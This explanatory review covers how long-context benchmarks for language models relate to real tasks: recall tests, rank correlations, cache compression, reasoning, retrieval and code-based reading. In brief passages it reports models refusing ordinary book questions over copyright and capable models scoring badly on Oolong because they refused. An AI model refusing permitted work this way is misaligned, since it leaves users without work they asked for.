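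Samiei and colleagues explain that with 40 actions per state, the model has to pick the right rule from 40 similar ones. But the second set has just as many similar rules, since each action appears in 40 of them. The difference may instead come from the order of the words in a rule, or from confusion about which of two states the model is in. The result is also less dramatic per step, since a 50% chance of completing 50 steps corresponds to 98.6% accuracy on each.

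*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* separates the length of a procedure from how far back the model has to look. In the easiest setting, each step uses the previous result and one of the two starting numbers. In the hardest, a step can use any of the last seven results. With the same numbers of steps, average accuracy was 24 points lower in the hardest setting. As procedures got longer, the first mistake was increasingly likely to be a wrong or skipped value rather than an arithmetic error. The needed values are only a few lines away, so these results are about choosing between similar items, not searching a long document.

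Input length also complicates the comparison, because dispersed evidence usually comes with more text. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites an experiment by Du and colleagues in which a longer input lowered performance even when the added text was only whitespace. Whitespace contains no distractors, so a test must keep input length constant to attribute a drop to dispersion.

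### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary dispersion and output length separately while keeping everything else the same, but two studies cover parts of this. When Moon and Lim shuffled the sentences in their salary chains, GPT-4o's score fell by about ten points, but its answer was a single amount. The four-part test in LongProc varies the amount of text before the model's output but always shuffles the connections.

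Path traversal would be a good basis for the full experiment. A script could generate a list of 1,000 connections, 400 of which make up a route. In one version, those 400 would be together and in order of travel. In another, the script would scatter them among the other 600. To vary output length, the script could ask for the whole route in one reply, or for four legs at a time in 100 separate prompts, each with the full list. The model would look up the same 400 connections either way.

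Scoring would have to count each leg separately and check it against the city the model had just named, so that one error didn't cause later legs to be marked wrong. Unfinished replies should have their own category. Another version could replace the 600 unused connections with unrelated text of the same length, to separate the effect of distance from the effect of similar sentences.

If dispersion explains the gap, scattering the sentences should lower accuracy per leg in short and long replies alike. If output length explains it, accuracy should be lower in the single long reply even when the sentences are in order. Scattering might also lower accuracy much more in the long reply than in the short ones, which would justify testing the two together, as LongProc does. The experiment would be cheap to run, and 100 routes would give 40,000 lookups in each condition, easily enough to distinguish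 99.5% accuracy from 99%.

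## Whether recall scores predict performance on other tasks

In 2024, recall scores ranked a mixed group of models in roughly the right order for other tasks, but mostly by separating the weak models from the strong ones. Among models that all had good recall, the scores were close to useless for predicting performance on harder tasks.

### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of models. Spearman's version, ρ, uses the difference *d* between each model's ranks on the two tests:

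ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

Ye and colleagues list three models' scores on both RULER and LongProc's web-page task. The table adds each model's rank and uses the corrected score for GPT-4o.

| Model | Web page to table | RULER, 64K tokens | RULER, 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
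| GPT-4o | 65.5 (1st) | 95.6 (1st) | 91.3 (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0 (2nd) | 90.5 (2nd) | 75.8 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.4 (3rd) | 89.8 (3rd) | 81.3 (2nd) |

At 64,000 tokens the rankings are identical, so Spearman's ρ is 1. At 128,000 tokens the two Llama models swap places. Their ranks each differ by one, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

Neither number means much with only three models. Three of the six possible rankings give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a random ranking would do as well half the time. The swap is probably real, though, since Hsieh and colleagues also measured a higher RULER score for the smaller Llama at 128,000 tokens.

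### Seven kinds of task

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven categories of task, with inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Category | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Synthetic recall | Finds planted values, in three of RULER's harder needle tasks and in a long dictionary of random identifiers |
| Retrieved passages | Answers a factual question from Wikipedia passages, most of which are distractors |
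| Cited answers | Answers in several sentences and cites the supporting passages |
| Re-ranking | Lists the ten passages most relevant to a query |
| Learning from examples | Classifies a text after seeing many labelled examples |
| Book questions | Answers questions about novels and film scripts |
| Summarising | Summarises a novel or a set of legal documents |

For each question, a search system retrieved distractor passages that seemed relevant but didn't contain the answer, which makes them harder to ignore than RULER's essays.

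Yen and colleagues calculated rank correlations between tasks at 128,000 tokens for 35 instruction-tuned models. The plain needle test correlated at most 0.8 with any of the real tasks, and RULER's average stayed below 0.85. RULER's needle tasks with competing needles correlated more strongly with the real tasks than the plain test did. HotpotQA, one of the sets of questions on retrieved passages, correlated more strongly still, and its scores rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels. RULER also has a HotpotQA task, but it makes up only a thirteenth of the average, and its distractors come from the same question set rather than from a search.

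Yen and colleagues chose the four tasks in their recall category partly because these correlated well with the real tasks. They then checked the choice by measuring how well the four together correlated with those same real tasks. Unless they used different models for the check, this correlation will be somewhat higher than it would be on new models.

### How good is 0.8?

The paper concludes that simple synthetic tasks are "poor predictors of real-world performance". That seems harsh for a correlation close to 0.8. If scores on both tests are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means that in about four out of five pairs of models, the one with the higher recall score also does better on the real task. With a correlation of 0.5, this would be true of two out of three pairs.

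The estimate is also imprecise. With 35 models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.64 to 0.89. Many of the models belong to the same few families, such as Llama, Phi and Qwen, so they provide less independent evidence than 35 unrelated models would.

The realistic tasks do not predict one another especially well either. Scores for answering with citations and for learning from examples correlated poorly with scores in the other categories. A developer who replaced the needle test with a single realistic task would still have a poor guide to some of the others, so Yen and colleagues recommend testing on several.

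### When every model scores 0 or 100

On the saturated needle test, most models got either a perfect score or close to zero, so its scores couldn't be used to rank models within either group.

Tied recall scores limit the correlation even if recall matters a great deal. Suppose 25 of 35 models score 100, the other ten score 0, and all 25 do better on the real task than any of the other ten. Tied models share the average of their ranks, so Spearman's ρ can't exceed 0.78. With a split of 30 and five, the maximum is 0.61. If all 35 score 100, the scores don't rank the models and the correlation is undefined.

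The needle test's correlations may therefore be close to the highest its scores allow. That would be a good reason to stop using it to compare models, but not evidence that finding facts is unrelated to performance on harder tasks. Tasks with competing needles probably predict better partly because their scores are more spread out between 0 and 100.

Models have since reached near-perfect scores on harder tests and longer inputs. *From 128K to 4M* (2025), which describes a way to extend the context windows of existing models, reports perfect needle retrieval at every length up to four million tokens.

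*CoPE* (2026) presents a change to how models represent position and compares several methods of doing so on inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. All the methods were nearly perfect on RULER's needle tasks, including those with competing needles, but they differed significantly on real tasks.

### One odd score can change a small comparison

Yen and colleagues also compared six leading models on RULER and HELMET at 128,000 tokens. The rank correlation between the models' average scores on the two benchmarks is only 0.14, mainly because Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked last on RULER, with 65.3, and second on HELMET, with 62.7.

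The RULER score looks wrong, because Hsieh and colleagues had measured 94.4 for Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same length. With their score, the correlation would be 0.66. In the HELMET experiments, the model also scored 45.3 on the plain needle test but 91.0 on the harder recall tasks. A model that can pick one identifier out of thousands can surely find a sentence about a magic number in an essay, so the low score more likely came from the prompt or the way the test was run than from poor recall.

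Yen and colleagues also criticize RULER for ranking the small Llama 3.1 above the large one, since larger models usually handle long inputs better. In this case the ranking may have been correct. On questions about retrieved passages at 128,000 tokens, the small model scored 59.5 and the large one 56.2, although the large one scored higher at every shorter length.

### High recall and poor citations

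The clearest failures of prediction are in the cited answers.

| Model | Recall, 128K | Cited answers, 8K | Cited answers, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9 | 45.4 | 44.3 |
| ProLong | 98.8 | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 36.3 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0 | 47.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.7 | 44.3 | 7.5 |

With 8,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 70B was one point behind GPT-4o on cited answers. With 128,000 tokens, it was 37 points behind. The task was the same at both lengths, so its difficulty can't explain the wider gap. Llama's recall score of 90.7 overstated how well it would do at the longer length, although recall scores still ranked the two models correctly.

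Choosing a model by its recall score can lead to the wrong choice for another task. ProLong, a small open model trained for long inputs, scored eight points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on recall but 42 points lower on answers with citations.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) offers one reason for such gaps. In its experiments, each input began with the evidence for a maths, coding or general question, followed by filler and then the question. All five models got substantially worse as the filler grew, even when they could repeat the evidence word for word. A model that can find a passage in a long text evidently won't always use it as well as it would in a short one.

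Some of the gaps between recall scores and scores on other tasks have little to do with input length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 94.7 on recall but 18.7 on cited answers and 12.6 on book questions. When Yen and colleagues read its outputs, they found that it often answered without the citation markers or refused because of copyright. These are still failures for a user who asked for citations.

Low recall doesn't rule out good results on other tasks either. Mistral Nemo scored 14.6 on recall and 84.0 on learning from examples, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 91.2 and 28.1. In the learning task, each round of examples covers every category, so a model that uses only the last part of a long prompt may still have enough examples.

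### The same comparison among strong models

Some of the 35 models can barely use 128,000 tokens. Almost any long-context test will separate those from GPT-4o, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between good models.

HELMET's main results list 22 models, of which 14 scored above 80 on recall. The table gives the rank correlations for both groups, calculated from the published scores at 128,000 tokens.

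| Predictor and task | All 22 models | 14 models with recall above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and cited answers | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Recall and book questions | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Retrieved passages and cited answers | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Retrieved passages and book questions | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Among the 14 stronger models, recall scores didn't predict either task. Questions on retrieved passages still did, which supports Yen and colleagues' advice to use such questions for quick checks during development. With 14 models, though, a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative.

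### Predicting long outputs

HELMET can't show directly whether recall predicts long generation, since its longest outputs are summaries and answers of a few sentences. But 13 of the 22 models also appear in LongProc, so we can compare their recall scores with their averages at LongProc's hardest level.

Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between LongProc scores and recall scores is 0.35 for recall at 128,000 tokens and 0.32 at 64,000, which is closer to the length of LongProc's inputs. ProLong ranks second on recall and tenth on LongProc. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks sixth on recall at 128,000 tokens and first on LongProc.

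The figure for questions on retrieved passages is barely higher, at 0.38. For cited answers it is 0.75, perhaps because they also require a model to follow a format while drawing on several passages.

This is weak evidence. The correlation of 0.35 comes from only 13 models, so the plausible range runs from about −0.25 to 0.75, and the two studies may have used slightly different versions of some models. Still, it suggests that a buyer in early 2025 who needed a model to produce long tables or plans would have learned little from recall scores. LongProc's averages also have the problems described earlier, such as strict scoring and tasks with almost nothing to find.

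### Newer correlation studies

*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) found almost the opposite of what HELMET found. It divides long-context reasoning into separate skills and introduces a small test for each. Scores on its needle test had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the average of several real-world benchmarks, and scores on its test with interfering text had one of 0.94. The correlation was only 0.17 for the synthetic half of Oolong, which depends on most of the input.

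The scores on this needle test must have been well spread out, because a test on which every model scored 0 or 100 couldn't reach a correlation of 0.95. That fits the idea that saturation, more than anything about recall, limited how well the original test predicted other scores. Oolong's low correlation is harder to interpret. Bertsch and colleagues found that some capable models scored badly on it because they refused or ran out of tokens, which would distort the ranking.

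*TrajLong* (2026) compares long-input tests with agent tasks, using five versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. Scores on MRCR, the test of retrieving one of several similar requests from a conversation, correlated at 0.72 with scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, but negatively with scores on two coding benchmarks. Scores on CorpusQA, which requires figures from many documents, correlated at 0.70 and 0.50 with those on the same two benchmarks.

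Five models are too few to establish that retrieval matters more in web research than in programming, though the idea is plausible. If five models were ordered at random, about one ordering in nine would give a correlation of 0.7 or more, and the study compares many pairs of tests, so some correlations that high could arise by chance. MRCR's correlation with SealQA, another search benchmark, was −0.56.

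High correlations can also come from general ability. *BABILong* (2024), a test of reasoning over facts hidden in books, reports that RULER's average score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, a set of short exam questions in 57 subjects. The correlation was nearly the same at every RULER length. A model that is good at most things will tend to do well on both RULER and long real tasks, so their scores can correlate even if RULER measures little that is specific to long inputs.

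This isn't a problem for a buyer, who only needs the ranking to be right, but it matters to researchers who change one part of a model and want to know what the change did. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) studies such changes and finds that most short benchmarks don't correlate strongly with RULER or HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens. One common adjustment to attention made training more stable but made the models worse at long inputs. RULER is still useful to these researchers because they could easily have missed that effect if they had run only short tests.

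### Checking compressed memory

As a model processes text, each of its attention heads stores a key and a value, each a list of numbers, for every token. This cache grows with the input and takes up a lot of memory. Many researchers try to shrink it by deleting the entries that seem least useful, then use RULER to check whether the model still works.

In *Predicting Future Utility*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide how much of the cache each head should keep. They deleted 80% of the cache before the model saw the question. The table compares their method with one that gives every layer an equal share, using Qwen2.5-32B with inputs of 16,000 tokens.

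| RULER task | Full cache | Equal shares | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle (average of 3 tasks) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Four values for one word | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Hardest task with competing needles | 100 | 1.0 | 46.8 |
| SQuAD questions | 79.4 | 36.4 | 71.6 |
| HotpotQA questions | 62.4 | 41.4 | 59.0 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 95.0 | 75.0 | 88.9 |

With equal shares, deleting 80% of the cache cut the model's SQuAD score by more than half. The score on the hardest task with competing needles also fell, but single-needle tests showed no noticeable drop.

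The new method is much better, but its average also obscures a large loss on one task. The score on that task fell by 53 points, which accounts for about four points of the six-point overall drop. On LongBench, a set of more realistic tasks, the average fell by only 0.3 points. Tang and colleagues call the degradation minimal, which is fair for LongBench but not for a user who needs one exact identifier from a list of similar ones.

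*Taming the Fragility of KV Cache Eviction in LLM Inference* (2025) estimates that one full RULER run at 32,000 tokens takes about nine GPU hours, and that covering all its models, methods and cache sizes would take 864. Its main experiments therefore use just two RULER tasks, a single needle in essays and four values for one word. Both are among the tasks whose scores hardly changed under equal shares in the table, although equal shares hurt scores on both when used with a different rule for choosing what to delete. The paper also reports results on all 13 tasks for one model. With time for only two tasks, a safer choice would be the hardest task with competing needles and a question-answering task.

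### Approving new architectures

Convenience also affects which tests researchers use for new kinds of attention. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), which trains models to attend to only part of a long input, uses the four RULER tasks that don't require downloading large collections of text. One of these hides a single needle in repeated filler sentences, the easiest kind of haystack. The paper also uses HELMET. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) cites HELMET as showing that tests like RULER don't predict real performance, but uses RULER's needle task as one of its main benchmarks. It also uses LongBench, and this combination is reasonable if the needle task is only meant to catch a broken method.

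Small differences in RULER scores may not be meaningful. *When Precision Meets Position* (2024) shows that a model's score fluctuates during long-context training, and recommends averaging five checkpoints from the last 50 steps. Without averaging, a researcher could pick a checkpoint that happened to score well and wrongly credit the architecture.

A method can also fail recall tests and still model text well. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built models that attend directly to only the last 8,000 tokens. The models retain some information from earlier text by updating some of their parameters as they process the input. At 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter version predicted the next token in books slightly better than a model with full attention, and processed the input 2.7 times as fast.

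On RULER's three single-needle tasks at that length, the new model found 6%, 5% and 3% of the needles, while the model with full attention found 99%, 86% and 64%. The last 8,000 tokens, which the new model could still attend to directly, are about 6% of the input, so it seems to have found needles only when they were among those tokens, and training on the earlier text preserved almost none of the others.

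Tandon and colleagues explain that their method compresses the text and drops details that seem irrelevant. A magic number in an essay is irrelevant by design, so the model might retain a turn in the plot much better. They didn't test this with questions about books or other suitable tasks. In their one test of long output, the models continued a book for 8,000 tokens, and the new model's text was more predictable to another language model than the text from the model with full attention. Predictable text can still contradict facts from the first chapter. For a job such as copying phone numbers from a long web page, the needle scores are a good reason to reject this model.

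## What reasoning steps, tools and splitting the input change

GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Oolong when software let it search or split the text than when it read the files directly. A long-input score therefore depends on both the model and the methods the tester allowed, such as answering at once, reasoning in writing first, taking notes, running code, or passing pieces of the text to other models. Each method improves results on some tasks, and several worsen them on others.

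### Checking one item at a time

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, gave models the short résumés of 100 invented students and asked for everyone from a certain university. GPT-4o always found the student when there was one match, found all the students 65% of the time when there were five, and never found them all when there were ten. Scoring that required every match explains only part of this drop. If each student were found independently, a 65% chance of finding all five would imply about 92% for each student, and GPT-4o would have found all ten 42% of the time.

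They then varied the instructions. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on the ten-match question and on a question about finding the one student whose grade average falls in a certain range. The token counts also cover two similar tests with lists of numbers.

| Instruction | One student, by grade range | Ten students, by university | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0% | 12 |
| Think step by step, but don't check every item | 37% | 10% | 340 |
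| Check every item | 100% | 20% | 1,500 |
| Check every item and keep a list of matches | 100% | 90% | 1,700 |

The last instruction replaces one hard search with 100 easy ones. At each step the model only has to find the next résumé and judge it, and at the end it can copy out the finished list. For *N* items with *n* matches, Yu and colleagues put the number of steps at

*N* + (*n*² + *n*)/2

The first term counts the checks. The second counts the names the model writes if it repeats the whole list after each addition, which is 1 + 2 + … + *n*. With 100 students and ten matches, the total is 100 + 55 = 155. That many steps are enough to solve the task but probably more than necessary, since a model could add a name without repeating the others.

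They also tried to read the answers to a three-match question from a model's internal activations. Just before the model wrote its first answer, they could recover the first match but mostly not the second or third. The model seems to look up matches one after another, which would explain why answering directly is so hard when there are many matches.

Checking 100 items took about 1,500 tokens, or 15 per item. At that rate, the 2,500 app reviews in a 128,000-token Oolong file would take 37,500 tokens of reasoning. A million-token file would take nearly 300,000, more than twice the usual output limit. DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of tokens on Oolong this way.

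### Losing facts while reasoning

Reasoning can also make a model worse at using the text, an effect Whitecross and Rahimi call "lost in thought". They gave small models a long dictionary of random keys and values, and either stated the key to look up or had the model solve a maths problem to get it. With inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B returned the right value 80.6% of the time when given the key and 27.1% when it had to solve the problem first. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode on, fell from 72.9% to 53.4%.

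Maths errors aren't the main cause of wrong answers. Whitecross and Rahimi took cases where the model had solved the maths problem, stopped it as it began to look up the value, and inserted the correct key and the first characters of the right entry. Even then, Llama copied the correct value only 40.7% of the time. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that the key was 2880, listed more than 250 other keys, and then gave a wrong value. When Whitecross and Rahimi inserted "2880," for it, exactly as in the dictionary, it gave the same wrong value again.

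It is less clear that longer reasoning lowers accuracy more. Qwen3-8B wrote only about 400 more tokens in the maths version than in the plain one. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote fewer tokens in the maths version, but its accuracy still fell from 61.1% to 32.0%. After solving the problem, that model tried to look up the value in only 41% of cases, so part of its loss came from skipping the lookup.

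RecaLLM lets a model quote from the input while it reasons. After the model writes a special marker to open a quotation, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact match with the input or the model's earlier output, until the model writes a closing marker. If the model has quoted "2880," and that text appears only once, it has to copy the value that follows. It can still quote an irrelevant passage or its own earlier mistake, so training rewards it for quoting the right evidence as well as for answering correctly.

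On the maths version, RecaLLM raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 23.0% to 97.6% with short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones. A version trained without forced copying did much worse on this task but better on questions that combine facts from several passages, scoring 70.2% against 62.2% for the version trained with it.

The HELMET results are the most relevant to long outputs. The Qwen model's recall score rose from 58.8 to 96.2, but its summarising score rose only from 41.3 to 44.0. The Llama version's recall also improved greatly, but its summarising score fell from 39.2 to 31.0. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the remaining difficulty is less in finding the evidence than in turning it into a coherent long text. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less when they reason.

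### Retrieval and notes

Many companies use retrieval to give a model long documents. Software cuts the documents into chunks and passes the model only those that best match the question. This works for questions that a few passages can answer, but it is poorly suited to CorpusQA, because a question about a whole group of companies matches each company's report about equally well, and the answer needs figures from all of them.

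Lu and colleagues compared retrieval with a memory agent, which reads the documents one chunk at a time, rewrites a fixed-size set of notes after each chunk, and finally answers from the notes alone. The table compares both methods with reading all the documents directly. All three use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Size of collection | Direct reading | Memory agent | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K tokens | 80.2% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
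| 1M | 50.7% | 45.0% | 17.4% |
| 4M | does not fit | 22.1% | 2.4% |
| 10M | does not fit | 11.1% | 1.2% |

The memory agent holds up much better than retrieval, but it does worse than direct reading wherever the documents fit in the window. It has to keep a figure for every company in its notes, which probably run out of room as the collection grows. Retrieval's scores at the two largest sizes are partly due to the setting for how many chunks the software fetches. In seven of the eight tests at those sizes, it fetched fewer chunks than there were documents, so it couldn't have collected a figure from each. Fetching more would help, but the model would again have to read a very long input.

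*The Pensieve Paradigm* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide what to read and what to forget. Its StateLM models first check the document's length and build a search index. They search the index, open a promising chunk, write the useful facts in a notebook, and delete the chunk from their context. They repeat this until the notes are enough to answer the question. On questions about novels, the 14-billion-parameter version took about 19 rounds per question and deleted something six times.

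On chat histories of about 115,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B scored 54.1% when it read them directly. The StateLM version scored 64.4% with a working context of 32,000 tokens. Both could read nearly all of the text, so the comparison is fairly clean.

In a needle test with two million tokens, StateLM found 84% of the needles and the ordinary model 1.7%. This result is more striking but less informative, because Liu and colleagues gave the ordinary model only the first 128,000 tokens, about 6% of the text, so it usually never received the needle. StateLM's own decline, from 100% at 32,000 tokens to 84% at two million, is better evidence of how well its note-taking works. Their result on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions over a fixed collection of documents, has the same problem. The score rose from about 5% with the ordinary model to 52% with StateLM, but the inputs averaged 552,000 tokens,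 several times the ordinary model's window.

Liu and colleagues turned off the search tool for the needle test because StateLM would score almost 100% at any length with it. That score would mostly measure the search tool rather than how well the model reads.

Models also have to be able to use such tools. With the same tools and detailed instructions but no special training, Qwen3-14B answered at most 30% of the questions about long documents, often because its context overflowed. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 80.7% on the novels with instructions alone. StateLM's keyword search also often misses evidence that uses different words from the question, much as models do in NoLiMa.

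### Reading through code

A model can also handle a long text without having all of it in its context. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab store the input as a variable in a Python session and give the model only a short description of it, including its length and first few words. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, cut it up, and send pieces to another model with a question (a sub-call). The program stores the replies, and the model can print some of them, write more code, and finally return a variable as its answer. The answer can therefore be longer than the model could write itself.

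The table shows GPT-5's results in several set-ups, where most sub-calls go to the cheaper GPT-5-mini. For the first task, the model needs a few documents out of 1,000. The second is a set of 50 Oolong tasks in which the model has to sort trivia questions by the type of answer they require. The third uses the same kind of data, but the model has to find every pair of users who meet certain conditions.

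| Set-up | 1,000 documents, 6M–11M tokens | Oolong, 131K | Oolong pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | does not fit | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without sub-calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and sub-calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Sub-calls that can make their own, to three levels | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |

Finding a few documents among 1,000 no longer requires a specialized method. An ordinary coding agent that could search a file answered 94% of these questions correctly, slightly more than any of the recursive versions.

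On Oolong, code without sub-calls did worse than direct reading. A program can count labels exactly, but keyword rules are a poor way to identify "What is a tonne?" as a request for a definition. With sub-calls, a model classifies the entries in small batches and the program counts the labels. The 12-point gain was measured on only 50 tasks, so its size is uncertain, but the open-weight Qwen3-Coder also gained 12 points, from 36 to 48.

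The pairs task shows how much the length of an answer can affect the score. In one run, Qwen3-Coder found 131 users who met the conditions, which makes 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. Writing them out would take tens of thousands of tokens, but a short loop can produce them instantly. GPT-5's score rose from 0.1 to 43.9 when it could use code, even without sub-calls. Its near-zero score for direct reading is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't understand the 32,000 tokens of input.

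An independent replication had mixed results. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tried the method with two open-weight models on Oolong inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% with direct reading to 60.0%, partly because it sometimes returned the code that would print the answer instead of the answer. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but much of this gain, which Wang calls dramatic, may have nothing to do with reading. An appendix explains that in the 0% run, DeepSeek had found the answers but written them in the wrong format.

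The method lowered scores on a plain needle test. DeepSeek fell from 100% to 85%, and to 70% when sub-calls could make their own sub-calls. When asked for the "magic numbers" that the text gave for the word "unknown", it once answered with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang used only 20 questions per test and ran each once, so the exact scores are unreliable, but both models had perfect scores when they simply read the text, and neither did with the method.

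### The set-up behind a laboratory's score

The scores that laboratories report for their own models also depend on the set-up. Agentpedia relays the GraphWalks results from Anthropic's June system card (2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5. GraphWalks fills the input with a list of connections between randomly named points. Some questions require the model to find every point with a connection to a given one, while others require it to find the points a certain number of steps away, which takes several rounds of lookups that depend on one another.

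On the first kind, Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 97.5 with inputs of up to a million tokens. So a model from mid-2026 could find nearly every match in a very long list of similar lines, whereas GPT-4o could not return ten matches from 100 résumés. On the second kind, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Following several links through a very long list was still a weakness, though newer models may have reduced it.

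According to jc-aiwiki, Mythos 5 ran with adaptive thinking at maximum effort, and Anthropic averaged five trials. The scores therefore describe a model that could reason at length before answering. Someone who chooses a lower effort setting to save time or money may get worse results. The scores also can't be compared directly with RULER scores from 2024, because Hsieh and colleagues began the answer for the model and left it little room to reason.

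### Is the gap only a ban on tools?

One view is that the gap between recall and harder long tasks is an artefact of testing models without tools. An accountant would use a spreadsheet to add up 2,500 figures, and a model can do the same sum in a Python session. Yu and colleagues point out that a database query would easily solve their retrieval tasks.

CorpusQA's answer key strongly supports this view, because language models extracted its figures from one document at a time. People checked 2,000 of the extracted records from two of the collections. They disagreed with the models on about 1% of the records in one collection and 6% in the other, and other reviewers who rechecked these disagreements sided with the models every time. The models of 2025 could therefore read these documents almost perfectly one at a time, although Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only half of the questions correctly when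 it read a million tokens at once.

That success depended on two steps: Lu and colleagues decided in advance which figures to extract, and they discarded any document on which the models' answers didn't agree. Someone with a new question about a fixed set of contracts can't choose the figures in advance or discard documents.

The opposing view is that tools replace one difficulty with others, starting with cost. Code and sub-calls raised GPT-5's average cost on Oolong from $0.14 to $0.43 per question. Zhang and colleagues report that across their tasks the median run was cheaper than direct reading, but a few runs that struggled to find an answer were very expensive. Delays can grow even more. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a needle by reading and 89 seconds with sub-calls. In a small test on CorpusQA's largest collections, a memory agent built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model took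 13 hours per question and got two of 12 right. Running sub-calls in parallel would reduce some of these delays.

The model also has to split the work without leaving anything out, and the published runs show that it can fail to do so. In one Oolong task, Qwen3-Coder had to say which of two labels was more common among 3,182 entries, but the printed code counts only the first 1,000. The answer happened to be right, but an exact count from the same code would have been far off. In a pairs task, the same model built up an answer from its sub-calls, ignored it, repeated the process several times, and returned a different answer that was wrong. These are failures to cover the input, the same kind that long-input tests are supposed to detect, but they occur in the model's program rather than in its reading.

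Splitting may also break the links between parts of a text. Oolong's trivia questions and CorpusQA's company reports can each be read alone, which makes them ideal for splitting. But in WildTrace's story of Jack and Mamie, a model that receives only Mamie's chapters cannot detect that her missing certificate resembles Jack's burned letters, which appear hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier.

Results on questions about large code repositories, where files depend on one another, weakly support this. Qwen3-Coder scored 66% when it could search the code but not make sub-calls, 56% with sub-calls, and 44% with three levels of sub-calls. However, Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline at greater depths to the model's frequent syntax errors, and GPT-5 did not show the same pattern, so lost links may not be the reason.

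The first view seems right about tasks that consist of many small, separate judgements. Low scores for direct reading on those tasks are weak evidence of what a well-built system can do, though they still matter to anyone who pastes a long file into a chat window and asks for a total. The case for that view is much weaker when understanding one part of a text depends on other parts. A good test would give the same model WildTrace's questions twice, once with the whole book in its context and once with only code and sub-calls, and report the cost of each.
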